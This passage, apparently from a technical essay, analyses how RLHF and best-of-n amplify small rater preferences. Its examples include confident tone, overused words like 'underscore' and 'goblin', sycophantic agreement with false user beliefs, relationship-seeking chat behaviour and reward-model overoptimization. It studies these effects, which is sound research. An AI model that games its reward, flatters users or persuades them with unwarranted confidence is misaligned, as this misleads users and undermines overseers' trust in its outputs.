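With the KL penalty, the same extra variation leaves the result at a given β unchanged. The weight exp(β r) splits into one factor for confidence and another for everything else, so the odds of confidence still rise by a factor of 1.5^β. But the policy now also moves toward answers that score well in other ways. At β = 10, this adds about 50 nats to the KL divergence if the normal distribution holds into its upper tail. The 1.6 nats in the table are only the part due to confidence. How far a slight preference grows depends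 on how hard developers optimize. If they allow only a small KL divergence and most of it comes from other qualities, confidence increases little.

Training amplifies good qualities by the same rule. If raters pick the correct answer over an incorrect one 75% of the time and the reward model can distinguish them, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3^β, which grows much faster with β than the 1.5^β for a confident tone. A confident tone need not crowd out correct answers. The danger is greatest on questions the base policy rarely answers correctly, because the reward favours the confident answers among the many wrong ones.

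Errors in the reward model can reverse the advantage of correctness over confidence. In the earlier example, raters cared more about correctness, but the reward model identified the correct answer only 60% of the time, so apparent correctness had a lead of 0.20 and confidence had a lead of 0.405. At β = 10, the odds of an apparently correct answer rise about 7-fold and those of a confident one rise 58-fold. Optimization has turned a twofold difference in the reward model's weights into an eightfold difference in how much the odds rise.

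### Maximizing a preference or matching it

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, distinguish between maximizing a preference and matching it. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. An accurate reward model scores that answer slightly higher, so a policy that maximizes the score with no penalty will give it every time, rather than 51% of the time as a policy that matched the raters would. Xiao and colleagues stress that the mismatch persists even with an "oracle" reward model, one that fully represents human preferences.

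The KL penalty stops the policy from going all the way to 100%, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will match the raters' preferences. In the formula for π*, the odds between two answers are guaranteed to match the raters' odds only if β is 1 and the base policy gives both answers the same probability. Otherwise, any match is a coincidence. Real base policies rarely give two answers the same probability. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one answer nearly all of their combined probability, possibly because the answers differed in length.

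The result can also fall short of the raters' preference. In the table, a 60% preference raises confidence's share only to 14% at β = 1, because the base policy starts so low. The share does not pass 60% until β reaches about 6.4. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human responses depends on the reward, the base policy and the human responses chosen for comparison. Any β above zero makes a feature with a positive lead more common, but the feature becomes a dominant habit only if β is large or the base policy already favors it.

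Xiao and colleagues tested penalty weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which correspond to β values of 1, 2 and 10 here. They also tried to match preferences directly by replacing the KL penalty with a reward for variety. With a small model, OPT-1.3B, this produced unreadable text, so they kept the KL penalty for answers to which the base policy assigned low probability. At β = 1, the revised method reduced their measure of the mismatch on Llama-2-7B from 2.23 to 1.57, so a substantial mismatch remained.

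Matching is not always better. If 25% of raters picked a wrong answer, nobody wants the model to give it 25% of the time, and Xiao and colleagues require matching only for questions with no single correct answer. It is also unclear what matching would mean for a confident tone, because a 60% win rate measures which of two versions raters prefer, not what share of answers they want to sound confident. Constant confidence would suit raters who all lean slightly toward it, but not a group split 60 to 40.

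*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same shift more generally. Reinforcement learning encourages a policy to give high-scoring answers with high probability, whereas ordinary language-model training encourages it to produce text about as often as that text appears in the training data. The paper notes that the resulting loss of variety can help or harm.

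### Words that spread after training

Word choice gives a rough test of the arithmetic, because words are easy to count. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and asked them to continue. One was the base model, and the other had been trained further, including on preferences. The verb "underscore" appeared about 4 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the other's, a 29-fold increase. "Nuanced" rose more than 80-fold, but that figure is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice in about 2.3 million words. The further-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did too.

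Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. They built 30 pairs of abstracts similar in length and content, with many of the overused words in one version and few in the other. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After the researchers removed careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the version with more of the words, a slight but statistically significant preference.

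By the formula above, a 52.4% preference multiplies a feature's odds by 1.10 for each unit of β. A 29-fold increase would then require a β of about 35, even if the whole preference came from a single word. Each abstract contained many of the words, so the preference for any one of them was probably weaker and the required β even larger. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but a preference this small explains its size only if the optimization was very strong. Llama's raters may have liked these words more than the participants did, or another part of the training may have contributed.

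Llama 3's developers used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under its usual assumptions, this method has the same optimum as KL-regularized training, so the formula still applies.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, this reward tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task. Responses in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times the rate in other responses. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

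Because this reward was meant to encourage a particular personality, the episode is evidence about optimization but provides little evidence about raters in general. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to samples with them. The formula doesn't account for this spread because it finds the best policy for each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI adds that developers can reinforce a habit by reusing the model's outputs as training examples.

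### When optimization increases sycophancy

In the examples so far, every confident answer has the same lead. Real answers that share a feature get a range of scores, and Shapira and colleagues work out when optimization makes the feature more common in that case. They apply the result to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. Let A equal 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. For any prompt and any β, their theorem gives

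change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(β r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers, and it is positive when agreeing answers have larger reward weights on average than other answers. The proof follows from the formula for π*, which gives the new share as the average of A × exp(β r) divided by Z. Subtracting the old share leaves the covariance divided by Z. The same equation holds for any other bounded property of an answer.

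When A can only be 0 or 1, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(β r) among agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects. A biased reward therefore has little effect when the base policy reliably states a fact regardless of what the user believes.

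For small β, exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r, so agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average scores the mean reward gap. Their theorem guarantees the direction of change only up to some value of β, because stronger optimization gives increasing weight to the highest scores.

Best-of-n has a similar rule. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The change in agreement is n × Cov(A, U^(n−1)), assuming no two drafts tie for the top score. The term U^(n−1) is the chance that the answer beats the other n − 1 drafts. With 16 drafts, an answer that scores higher than 99% of the base policy's answers has about an 86% chance of winning, while a median answer has almost none. The change therefore depends mainly on how common agreement is among the highest-scoring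 answers. This rule is exact for best-of-n, whereas reinforcement learning only approximates π*.

### From the raters' bias to the reward's

To trace the gap in scores back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues take every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer and convert the raters' preference into log-odds. They call the average the mixed-pair bias statistic, B. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every such pair, B is 0.405. They leave out comparisons between two agreeing answers because those don't measure whether raters prefer agreement to correction.

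If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the mean reward gap equals B. A positive B then means weak optimization will increase sycophancy. Raters may prefer responses that agree with the user, whichever side of an issue the user takes, and the reward model can then learn to reward agreement itself.

When the choices do not fit the model, the gap can fall below B by at most ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted preferences, and all the actual and predicted preferences lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the preferences lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 3 percentage points, the gap could be up to 0.33 smaller than B. With a B of 0.405, the gap would still be at least about 0.07.

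B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but B is −0.02 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins in log-odds. Very weak optimization then makes agreement slightly less common, mainly by removing the bad answers. Once β exceeds about 0.03 in this example, optimization favours the popular agreeing answers enough to increase sycophancy.

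Excellent corrections offer better protection. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. Raters choose agreement in about 72% of mixed comparisons, and B is clearly positive. If the base policy agrees half the time, agreement rises to about 70% at β = 1 but falls to about 20% at β = 3, where the few excellent corrections receive most of the policy's probability. Conversely, a small number of extremely high-scoring sycophantic answers can make strong optimization harmful even where weak optimization helps.

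Sometimes no set of scores can represent what the raters chose. In another example by Shapira and colleagues, agreeing answer b beats correction d 98% of the time, d beats correction c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. These preferences form a circle, so any set of scores must get at least one of them wrong. With a fourth answer included, the raters' bias towards agreement, B, is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model's error happens to work against that bias, leaving a gap of −0.07 in favour of correction.

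These results take B as given and do not explain why raters would prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an answer that supports a belief they don't share, or may share the misconception. They conjecture, but did not test, that bias will be stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, as happens when a company collects ratings from users.

### What happened with real reward models

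To measure the gap in practice, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken user belief to factual questions. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other conversations, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by giving a language model different instructions. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

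Each of the three reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, they scored the correction higher.

The researchers next used best-of-n with the same reward model on answers from a different language model, splitting the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher on average. Sycophancy increased with n on prompts where agreement had scored higher. It fell on the others, so more optimization made the selected answers there more truthful.

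This was partly expected, since the reward model that measured the gap also chose the answers. The prediction could still have failed if a few extreme scores had decided the outcome, or if the second model's answers had differed too much from the first's. The test shows that neither problem dominated, but the researchers did not measure B in human comparisons, so they cannot conclude from it that raters' bias caused the gap.

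They also point out that the instructions for generating agreeing answers forbade any suggestion that the user might be wrong, which may have made these answers sound more encouraging or assertive. Part of the gap could reflect a preference for that style. The style might be persuasive too, but preferring it would not be evidence of a preference for agreement.

A model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic across all the prompts than the model it started from. This can happen even if agreement scores higher on only a minority of prompts. If a policy agrees only 5% of the time on the prompts where correction scores higher, sycophancy there can fall by at most 5 points. It can rise much more on prompts where agreement scores higher and the policy is undecided. The comparison is weaker evidence than the best-of-n test because the researchers used an existing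 public model and did not train one against the reward models they had measured.

### Why nothing has to plan ahead

Best-of-n shows most clearly that amplification requires no planning. The base policy writes its drafts as usual, and a line of code keeps the one with the highest score. The selected answers can be far more confident than the typical draft, even though no part of the system worked out that confidence would persuade readers.

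Reinforcement learning changes the policy by scoring individual outputs and making the high-scoring ones more probable. If confident answers tend to score higher, the policy becomes more confident, whether or not it represents how readers react. The reward model needs some internal feature that correlates with a confident tone, but it does not need to represent that tone as persuasive. The forum post *The Goblins Are the Paperclips* argues similarly that OpenAI's goblin habit required reward signals and shared parameters but no strategic agency. Selection alone can explain why the habit grew where the reward applied, and shared parameters help explain why it spread to other prompts.

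Training can therefore make a policy more persuasive without the policy planning to persuade, though a policy might still plan to. A policy that represented persuasion as a goal might give the same confident answers as one that didn't, so counting those answers would not distinguish the two. A developer who found no sign of such a goal inside a model would still have to check whether training had made the model more persuasive.

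When training scores each reply separately, it does not select for strategies that unfold over several turns. For example, agreeing with a user on a minor point might make them more likely to accept a false claim four replies later. The agreement would get no credit for that later effect, so it would become more common only if it scored well by itself.

Developers could instead score whole conversations. The formula would still hold, with y standing for a conversation, and selection could in principle favour a strategy that no part of the system had planned. But the base policy would first have to produce the whole sequence by chance. If a strategy has five steps and the policy takes each of them 10% of the time, the full sequence appears once in 100,000 conversations, and best-of-16 would have about a 0.016% chance of including it. The ideal policy π* gives these rare conversations their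 full weight, but actual training learns only from the conversations it samples. A policy able to plan could find the sequence far more often, so planning could matter much more for long strategies than for a confident tone.

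## What happens beyond the range of text that raters compared

Even after every answer is confident, optimization can keep making each one more confident. "The wall is probably too narrow to see" can become "The wall is too narrow to see", and then "It is beyond dispute that nobody could ever see the wall". Raters mostly judged answers from the base policy or models close to it, so they may never have seen answers as emphatic as the optimized policy's.

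### How far a feature can move

Let x measure how confident an answer sounds. Suppose that x follows a normal distribution across the base policy's answers, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (In this section σ always means a standard deviation, not the logistic function of the earlier formulas.) Suppose also that the reward rises in a straight line with confidence, so r = ax. The formula for the best policy then gives

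π*(x) ∝ exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(βax)

Completing the square in the exponent turns this product into another normal curve, with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + βaσ². Optimization slides the whole curve upward without changing its shape. The KL divergence between two normal curves of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so

shift in the mean = σ√(2 · KL)

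The result does not depend on a, the weight the reward model gives to confidence. A smaller a requires a larger β to reach the same KL divergence, but the resulting policy is the same.

If a policy diverges from the base model by 10 nats, all of it in confidence, its average answer is √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations more confident than the base average. Only about one base answer in 250,000 is that confident, so a collection of 100,000 rated answers would probably contain none. If raters pick the more confident of two answers 60% of the time when the answers differ by 1σ, the policy reaches this level at a β of about 11.

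A real reward model responds to many features. The KL divergences of independent features add up, so splitting 10 nats equally over ten features leaves 1 nat for each. Each feature then moves by about 1.4σ, a level that one base answer in 13 already reaches. When the features have unequal weights, each one's share of the KL divergence equals its share of the variance in the scores. If a one-standard-deviation increase in confidence raises the score by 0.405, and all other qualities together give the scores a standard deviation of 1, then confidence accounts for 14% of the 10 nats and moves by 1.7σ.

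Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a more general rule. For any property J of an answer, including its quality as people rate it, light optimization to a KL divergence of d changes the average of J by about

A√d + Bd, where A = √2 × Cov(J, r) / σ_r

and σ_r is the standard deviation of the scores. The first term is the shift above multiplied by the correlation between the property and the score. For confidence in the last example, that correlation is 0.375, which gives 1.7σ again. The coefficient B describes how the curve bends, and a negative B means that the gain has begun to level off. Choi and colleagues checked their predictions only up to 0.1 nats. At 10 nats the first term is exact if the property and the score are jointly normal, which nobody can verify in a tail that contains one answer in 250,000.

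The shift of σ√(2 · KL) is also an upper limit for any feature whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this for rewards, and the proof also covers a feature if we treat it as the reward. A better training algorithm cannot exceed this limit, but a feature with heavier tails can. Length may be such a feature, since a few answers are very long. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance to obtain a limit for these cases.

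Actual training usually raises the score less than the limit allows. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence without assuming any particular distribution. For normally distributed scores, the result agrees with the square-root formula. In experiments on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to the best possible trade-off, but the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well below it. In a small test by Choi and colleagues, direct preference optimization (DPO) produced about half of the ideal policy's gain at the same KL divergence. Some of the changes made in real training evidently do not raise the score, so 4.5σ is an idealized bound and a poor forecast of the actual gain.

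### How far features moved in real training

The earlier figures on lists and summary length come from experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, who tracked several features of a policy's answers during reinforcement learning. They trained policies against each of five reward models and against the average of the five, then compared the outputs with the answers that raters had preferred and rejected.

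| Feature | In the human comparisons | After training on the averaged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing a list | about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | about 50% |
| Length of summaries | preferred ones slightly longer | doubled |
| Copying from the source text | slight preference for more | doubled |

Three of the five reward models, used alone, also raised the share of lists to about 50%. To measure copying, the researchers found the longest sequence of characters that appears in both the summary and the original post in the same order, with gaps allowed.

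The list result is about frequency, like the examples in the previous section. Length and copying are closer to intensity, because the typical summary changed. The optimized summaries were much longer on average than the ones raters had preferred, but an average cannot show whether they were longer than every summary in the comparisons. The results therefore do not establish that the policy left the range of the data altogether.

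In another experiment, the reward came from a model trained to judge whether a summary of a news article is factually consistent with the article. This time the summaries became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so leaving out numbers was probably an easy way to score well. Whether optimization increases or decreases a feature thus depends on what the reward measures, and even a reward for accuracy can push a policy toward less informative text.

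Length, lists and copying are mostly features of format, so they are evidence about persuasion only by analogy. The same arithmetic applies to length and to a confident tone, but a longer summary may cover more of the post, and copying may make it more accurate. People did not judge whether the extra lists or copying made the answers more convincing.

Some of the growth in length probably came from model error. Stiennon and colleagues, who collected the summary comparisons that Eisenstein and colleagues used, had labelers make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also shortened a summary, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. That model gave length more weight than people did. Length also accounted for part of people's preference for the finished policy's summaries.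 Controlling for it reduced the policy's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

Answers can grow longer than those raters compared even in DPO, which uses no separate reward model. We can use the formula for π* to recover a reward from the trained policy, because the logarithm of π(y)/π_base(y) equals βr(y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) calculated this logarithm for answers that their trained models wrote to new prompts, then used linear regression to find how much of its variation length could explain.

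Length explained much more of the reward in a model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. It also explained more when training kept the policy close to its starting point. This second result is about length's share of the reward, not how long the answers became. In the linear model above, that share would be the same at every β. Rafailov and colleagues suggest instead that a policy relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to its starting point. If so, length and perhaps other surface features could account for a disproportionate part of what light training changes.

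Training could also overuse features other than length. When the training objective included a correction for length, quality as judged by GPT-4 still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the fall may even have been worse.

### Why tone can grow after correctness has run out

Once a policy usually answers factual questions correctly, any large further gain in score has to come from something other than correctness, because a correct answer cannot be made more correct.

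Suppose the base policy is right half the time, raters pick the correct answer 75% of the time, and the reward model can recognize correct answers. At β = 3, the policy is already right 96% of the time, so raising β to 10 can add only about 0.04 to the average score through correctness. If confidence is normally distributed and each standard deviation adds 0.405 to the score, the same increase in β adds about 1.15 through a more confident tone, which is nearly all of the total gain.

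As long as tone and correctness vary independently, the policy keeps its correct answers and states them with increasing confidence. Accuracy falls when the policy must trade one for the other. In this example, correctness adds 1.10 to the score, as much as 2.7 standard deviations of confidence, so a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one if its confidence is greater by more than that. On a question where the honest answer is "historians disagree", there may be no way to state the correct answer as confidently as a wrong one.

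Computer programs offer a cleaner test because software can check whether they work. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reward models choose the best of up to 32 candidate answers, then checked the chosen answer against the truth. On one set of programming problems, many of the reward models over-optimized, meaning that beyond some number of candidates, adding more led to worse picks. Their picks declined, and didn't just level off, because among the highest-scoring programs, the other qualities that raised scores worked against correctness.

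Reward can also stop rising while quality is still improving. If raters cannot tell a good proof from an excellent one, their comparisons give the excellent proof no advantage, and a reward model trained on them learns little that would make it score that proof higher. The limit that matters for training is the point where raters stop noticing improvement, which may come early in subjects they know poorly.

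The contrast between quality and rhetoric does not always hold. An essay can nearly always use better evidence, and some persuasive features have a limit. For instance, an answer that already agrees with the user completely cannot agree more, although it can add praise.

### Three ways raters might respond

The reward model has to extrapolate beyond the range of answers that raters compared. If it extends the straight-line relationship between confidence and reward, an answer with confidence 4.5σ above average scores about 1.8 higher than an average one, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will prefer it 86% of the time. The raters never compared such answers, so the prediction could be badly wrong.

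Suppose raters' approval follows the line up to 2σ, which only about 2% of base answers exceed. Answers beyond that level might persuade raters still more, have no further effect, or put them off.

| Effect of more confidence beyond 2σ | Raters who choose the answer at 4.5σ | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Approval keeps rising at the same rate | 86% | 86% |
| Approval stays level | 69% | 86% |
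| Approval falls at the same rate | 45% | 86% |

If raters' approval keeps rising with the reward model's score beyond the range of text they compared, all of the error is in the raters' judgments. New comparisons would agree with the scores and a trial with users would look like a success, so only checking the outputs against known answers could reveal the error.

If approval levels off or falls, the reward model overestimates it. This is an error in the model, and new comparisons of the optimized answers could correct it. Levelling off is the milder case, because people still like the optimized answers more than ordinary ones. The policy has changed more than it needed to, though, and its answers may have become worse in other ways.

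Instead of extending the trend, the reward model's scores might also level off where people's responses do, or fall while people still respond. But training favors high scores, so it tends to find the places where the extrapolated scores are too high. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that a policy can move into regions where separately trained reward models all extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

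### What people made of stronger doses

In the classic test, from 2020, Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' approval fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. Because the predictions were compared with the labelers' own approval, the gap measures the reward model's error.

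The samples suggest which features the policy had overused. The summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge complained that he "stubbornly postponees" the repair "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and ended with swearing and "pls halp". Summaries of posts about a roommate's rent, a job search and a plan to start gymnastics followed nearly the same template. People who post on advice forums often describe an obstacle, say what they have tried and ask for help, so a good summary would often mention these things. The policy seems to have learned to include them whether or not they were in the post, and to make them sound as urgent as possible.

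Readers clearly disliked the summaries, but the summaries were also misspelled, repetitive and sometimes false, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to fluent text that differs only in being more urgent. The policy had also moved very far from its starting point, to a KL divergence of about 250. If all of that divergence came from shifting the mean of a single normally distributed feature, the shift would be 22 standard deviations. At that distance, the idealized formula no longer describes anything a language model could write.

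Newer studies keep the text fluent and directly vary how strongly it validates the user. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each with an AI reply. The replies were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic", the last of which glorified the user's view. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and fell for the two sycophantic levels, as would be expected if excessive validation puts readers off.

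Warmth also mostly peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again for the most extreme flattery. Yu and Rau suggest that people in such situations may take strong validation as emotional support. However, the participants were reading about someone else's conflict, and people might judge flattery about their own lives differently.

The kind of flattery matters as well as the amount. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who considered a chatbot obsequious also tended to trust it less and find it less attractive, while those who thought it was excited for them rated it more favourably. These are correlations, so people who already liked the chatbot may have described its manner more kindly.

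*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), however, reports that participants trusted a sycophantic model more than a non-sycophantic one. Their confidence in its ability was 6% higher in a study with hypothetical chats and 8% higher in one with live chats, and their belief in its integrity was 6% and 9% higher. A comparison of two versions cannot show where approval peaks. The sycophantic version may have been mild enough that more flattery would still have raised approval, or people may tolerate more flattery in a live conversation than on a questionnaire.

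People may need to notice a technique before it can put them off. In Yu and Rau's study, participants' ratings of how sycophantic a reply seemed rose most sharply between the affirmative and sycophantic levels, which is also where trust began to fall. An assertive tone may be harder to recognize as a technique, and raters in the earlier study by Hosking and colleagues were more likely to miss factual errors in assertive answers. If so, approval might keep rising for confident falsehoods well after it had started to fall for open praise. None of these studies tested this directly, which would require training policies against one reward model at several optimization strengths, then measuring both people's approval and the accuracy of the answers.

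Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, come closest to measuring a full dose-response curve. They altered Llama 3.1 70B's internal activations to vary how much it used humour, self-disclosure and claims of feelings to build a personal relationship with the user. The five settings ran from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). In a randomized trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

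Participants found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most engaging and likeable, and rated more strongly relationship-seeking versions lower. Across the month, relationship-seeking versions scored about 7 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones for engagement on a 100-point scale, but no higher for helpfulness. The behaviour therefore fits the description of a persuasive feature, at least if users can judge what helps them. By the researchers' measurements, the median model released in 2025 already behaved like a version with a setting of 0.28. Comparisons of such models' answers would cover more of the range over which ratings rise than comparisons of Llama's ordinary answers, but might still include few answers from beyond the peak.

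Relationship-seeking versions also lost some of their appeal over time. Their advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session, as people tired of them slightly and warmed to the colder versions. A reward model trained on first impressions would miss this change even if it predicted those impressions perfectly. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences used in training systematically overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

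People stayed attached to the models even as their approval fell. Participants who talked to relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month while their enjoyment declined.

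## What the overoptimization scaling results measure, and what they leave out

Human labels are expensive, so tests like the one by Stiennon and colleagues cover only a few policies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which gave them enough labels to trace the whole curve of improvement and decline. Their experiment is the usual evidence that optimizing too hard against a reward model makes answers worse, but they measured that decline with the large reward model's scores rather than human ratings.

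### A reward model in place of the raters

The replacement, known as the gold reward model, is the 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues trained for InstructGPT. A policy wrote two answers to the same prompt, and the answer that the gold model scored higher always won. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each of the smaller models, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

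The smaller model's score is the proxy reward and the gold model's score is the gold reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the difference in size imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

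Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and they measured the gold reward in standard deviations. A single model stood in for the raters and labeled every comparison, so the labels contain no disagreements between raters and no accidental errors.

One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model chose the best of 10 drafts, it picked "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 1,000 drafts, it picked a description of a tornado, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. Results for a single question vary erratically, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

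### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Both α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements separately for the two methods. Here β describes how strongly the gold reward bends downward as the policy moves away from its starting point, whereas in the earlier sections it was the optimization strength.

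For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β). The gain is all gone by d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β e^(α/β − 1). The gain disappears at d = e^(α/β), or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Some made-up coefficients show how this works:

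| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.25) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats, about 150 drafts | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 16 nats, about 24 million drafts | 148 nats |

With coefficients like these, best-of-n would lose some of its gain in practice but not all of it, because nobody draws 24 million drafts. Reinforcement learning can go past its peak much more easily.

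The best-of-n formula is α√KL − β·KL, which has the same shape as the rule that Choi and colleagues derived for very light optimization. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, or about 6 nats, and then tested it with up to 60,000 drafts, or about 10 nats. The prediction held, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data already collected.

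The reinforcement-learning formula is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimization, but Gao and colleagues tried alternatives that fit and extrapolated worse. They also failed to find a good formula for the proxy reward. It grows roughly in proportion to d, as the normal-curve calculation in the previous section suggests, but the relationship is too rough for accurate predictions.

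### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size, and only β changed, falling as the models grew. A modest fall in β has a large effect because β appears in the exponent of the formula for the peak. In the example above, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 3.1.

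More comparisons also helped, although the coefficients followed no simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Pure guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

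Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same size. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, so a trend with size could still exist.

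In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had the same gold reward as one trained without it but a higher proxy reward, so the gap between the two scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other runs.

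KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

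Developers can also repeat the whole process with fresh comparisons. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal rounds. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

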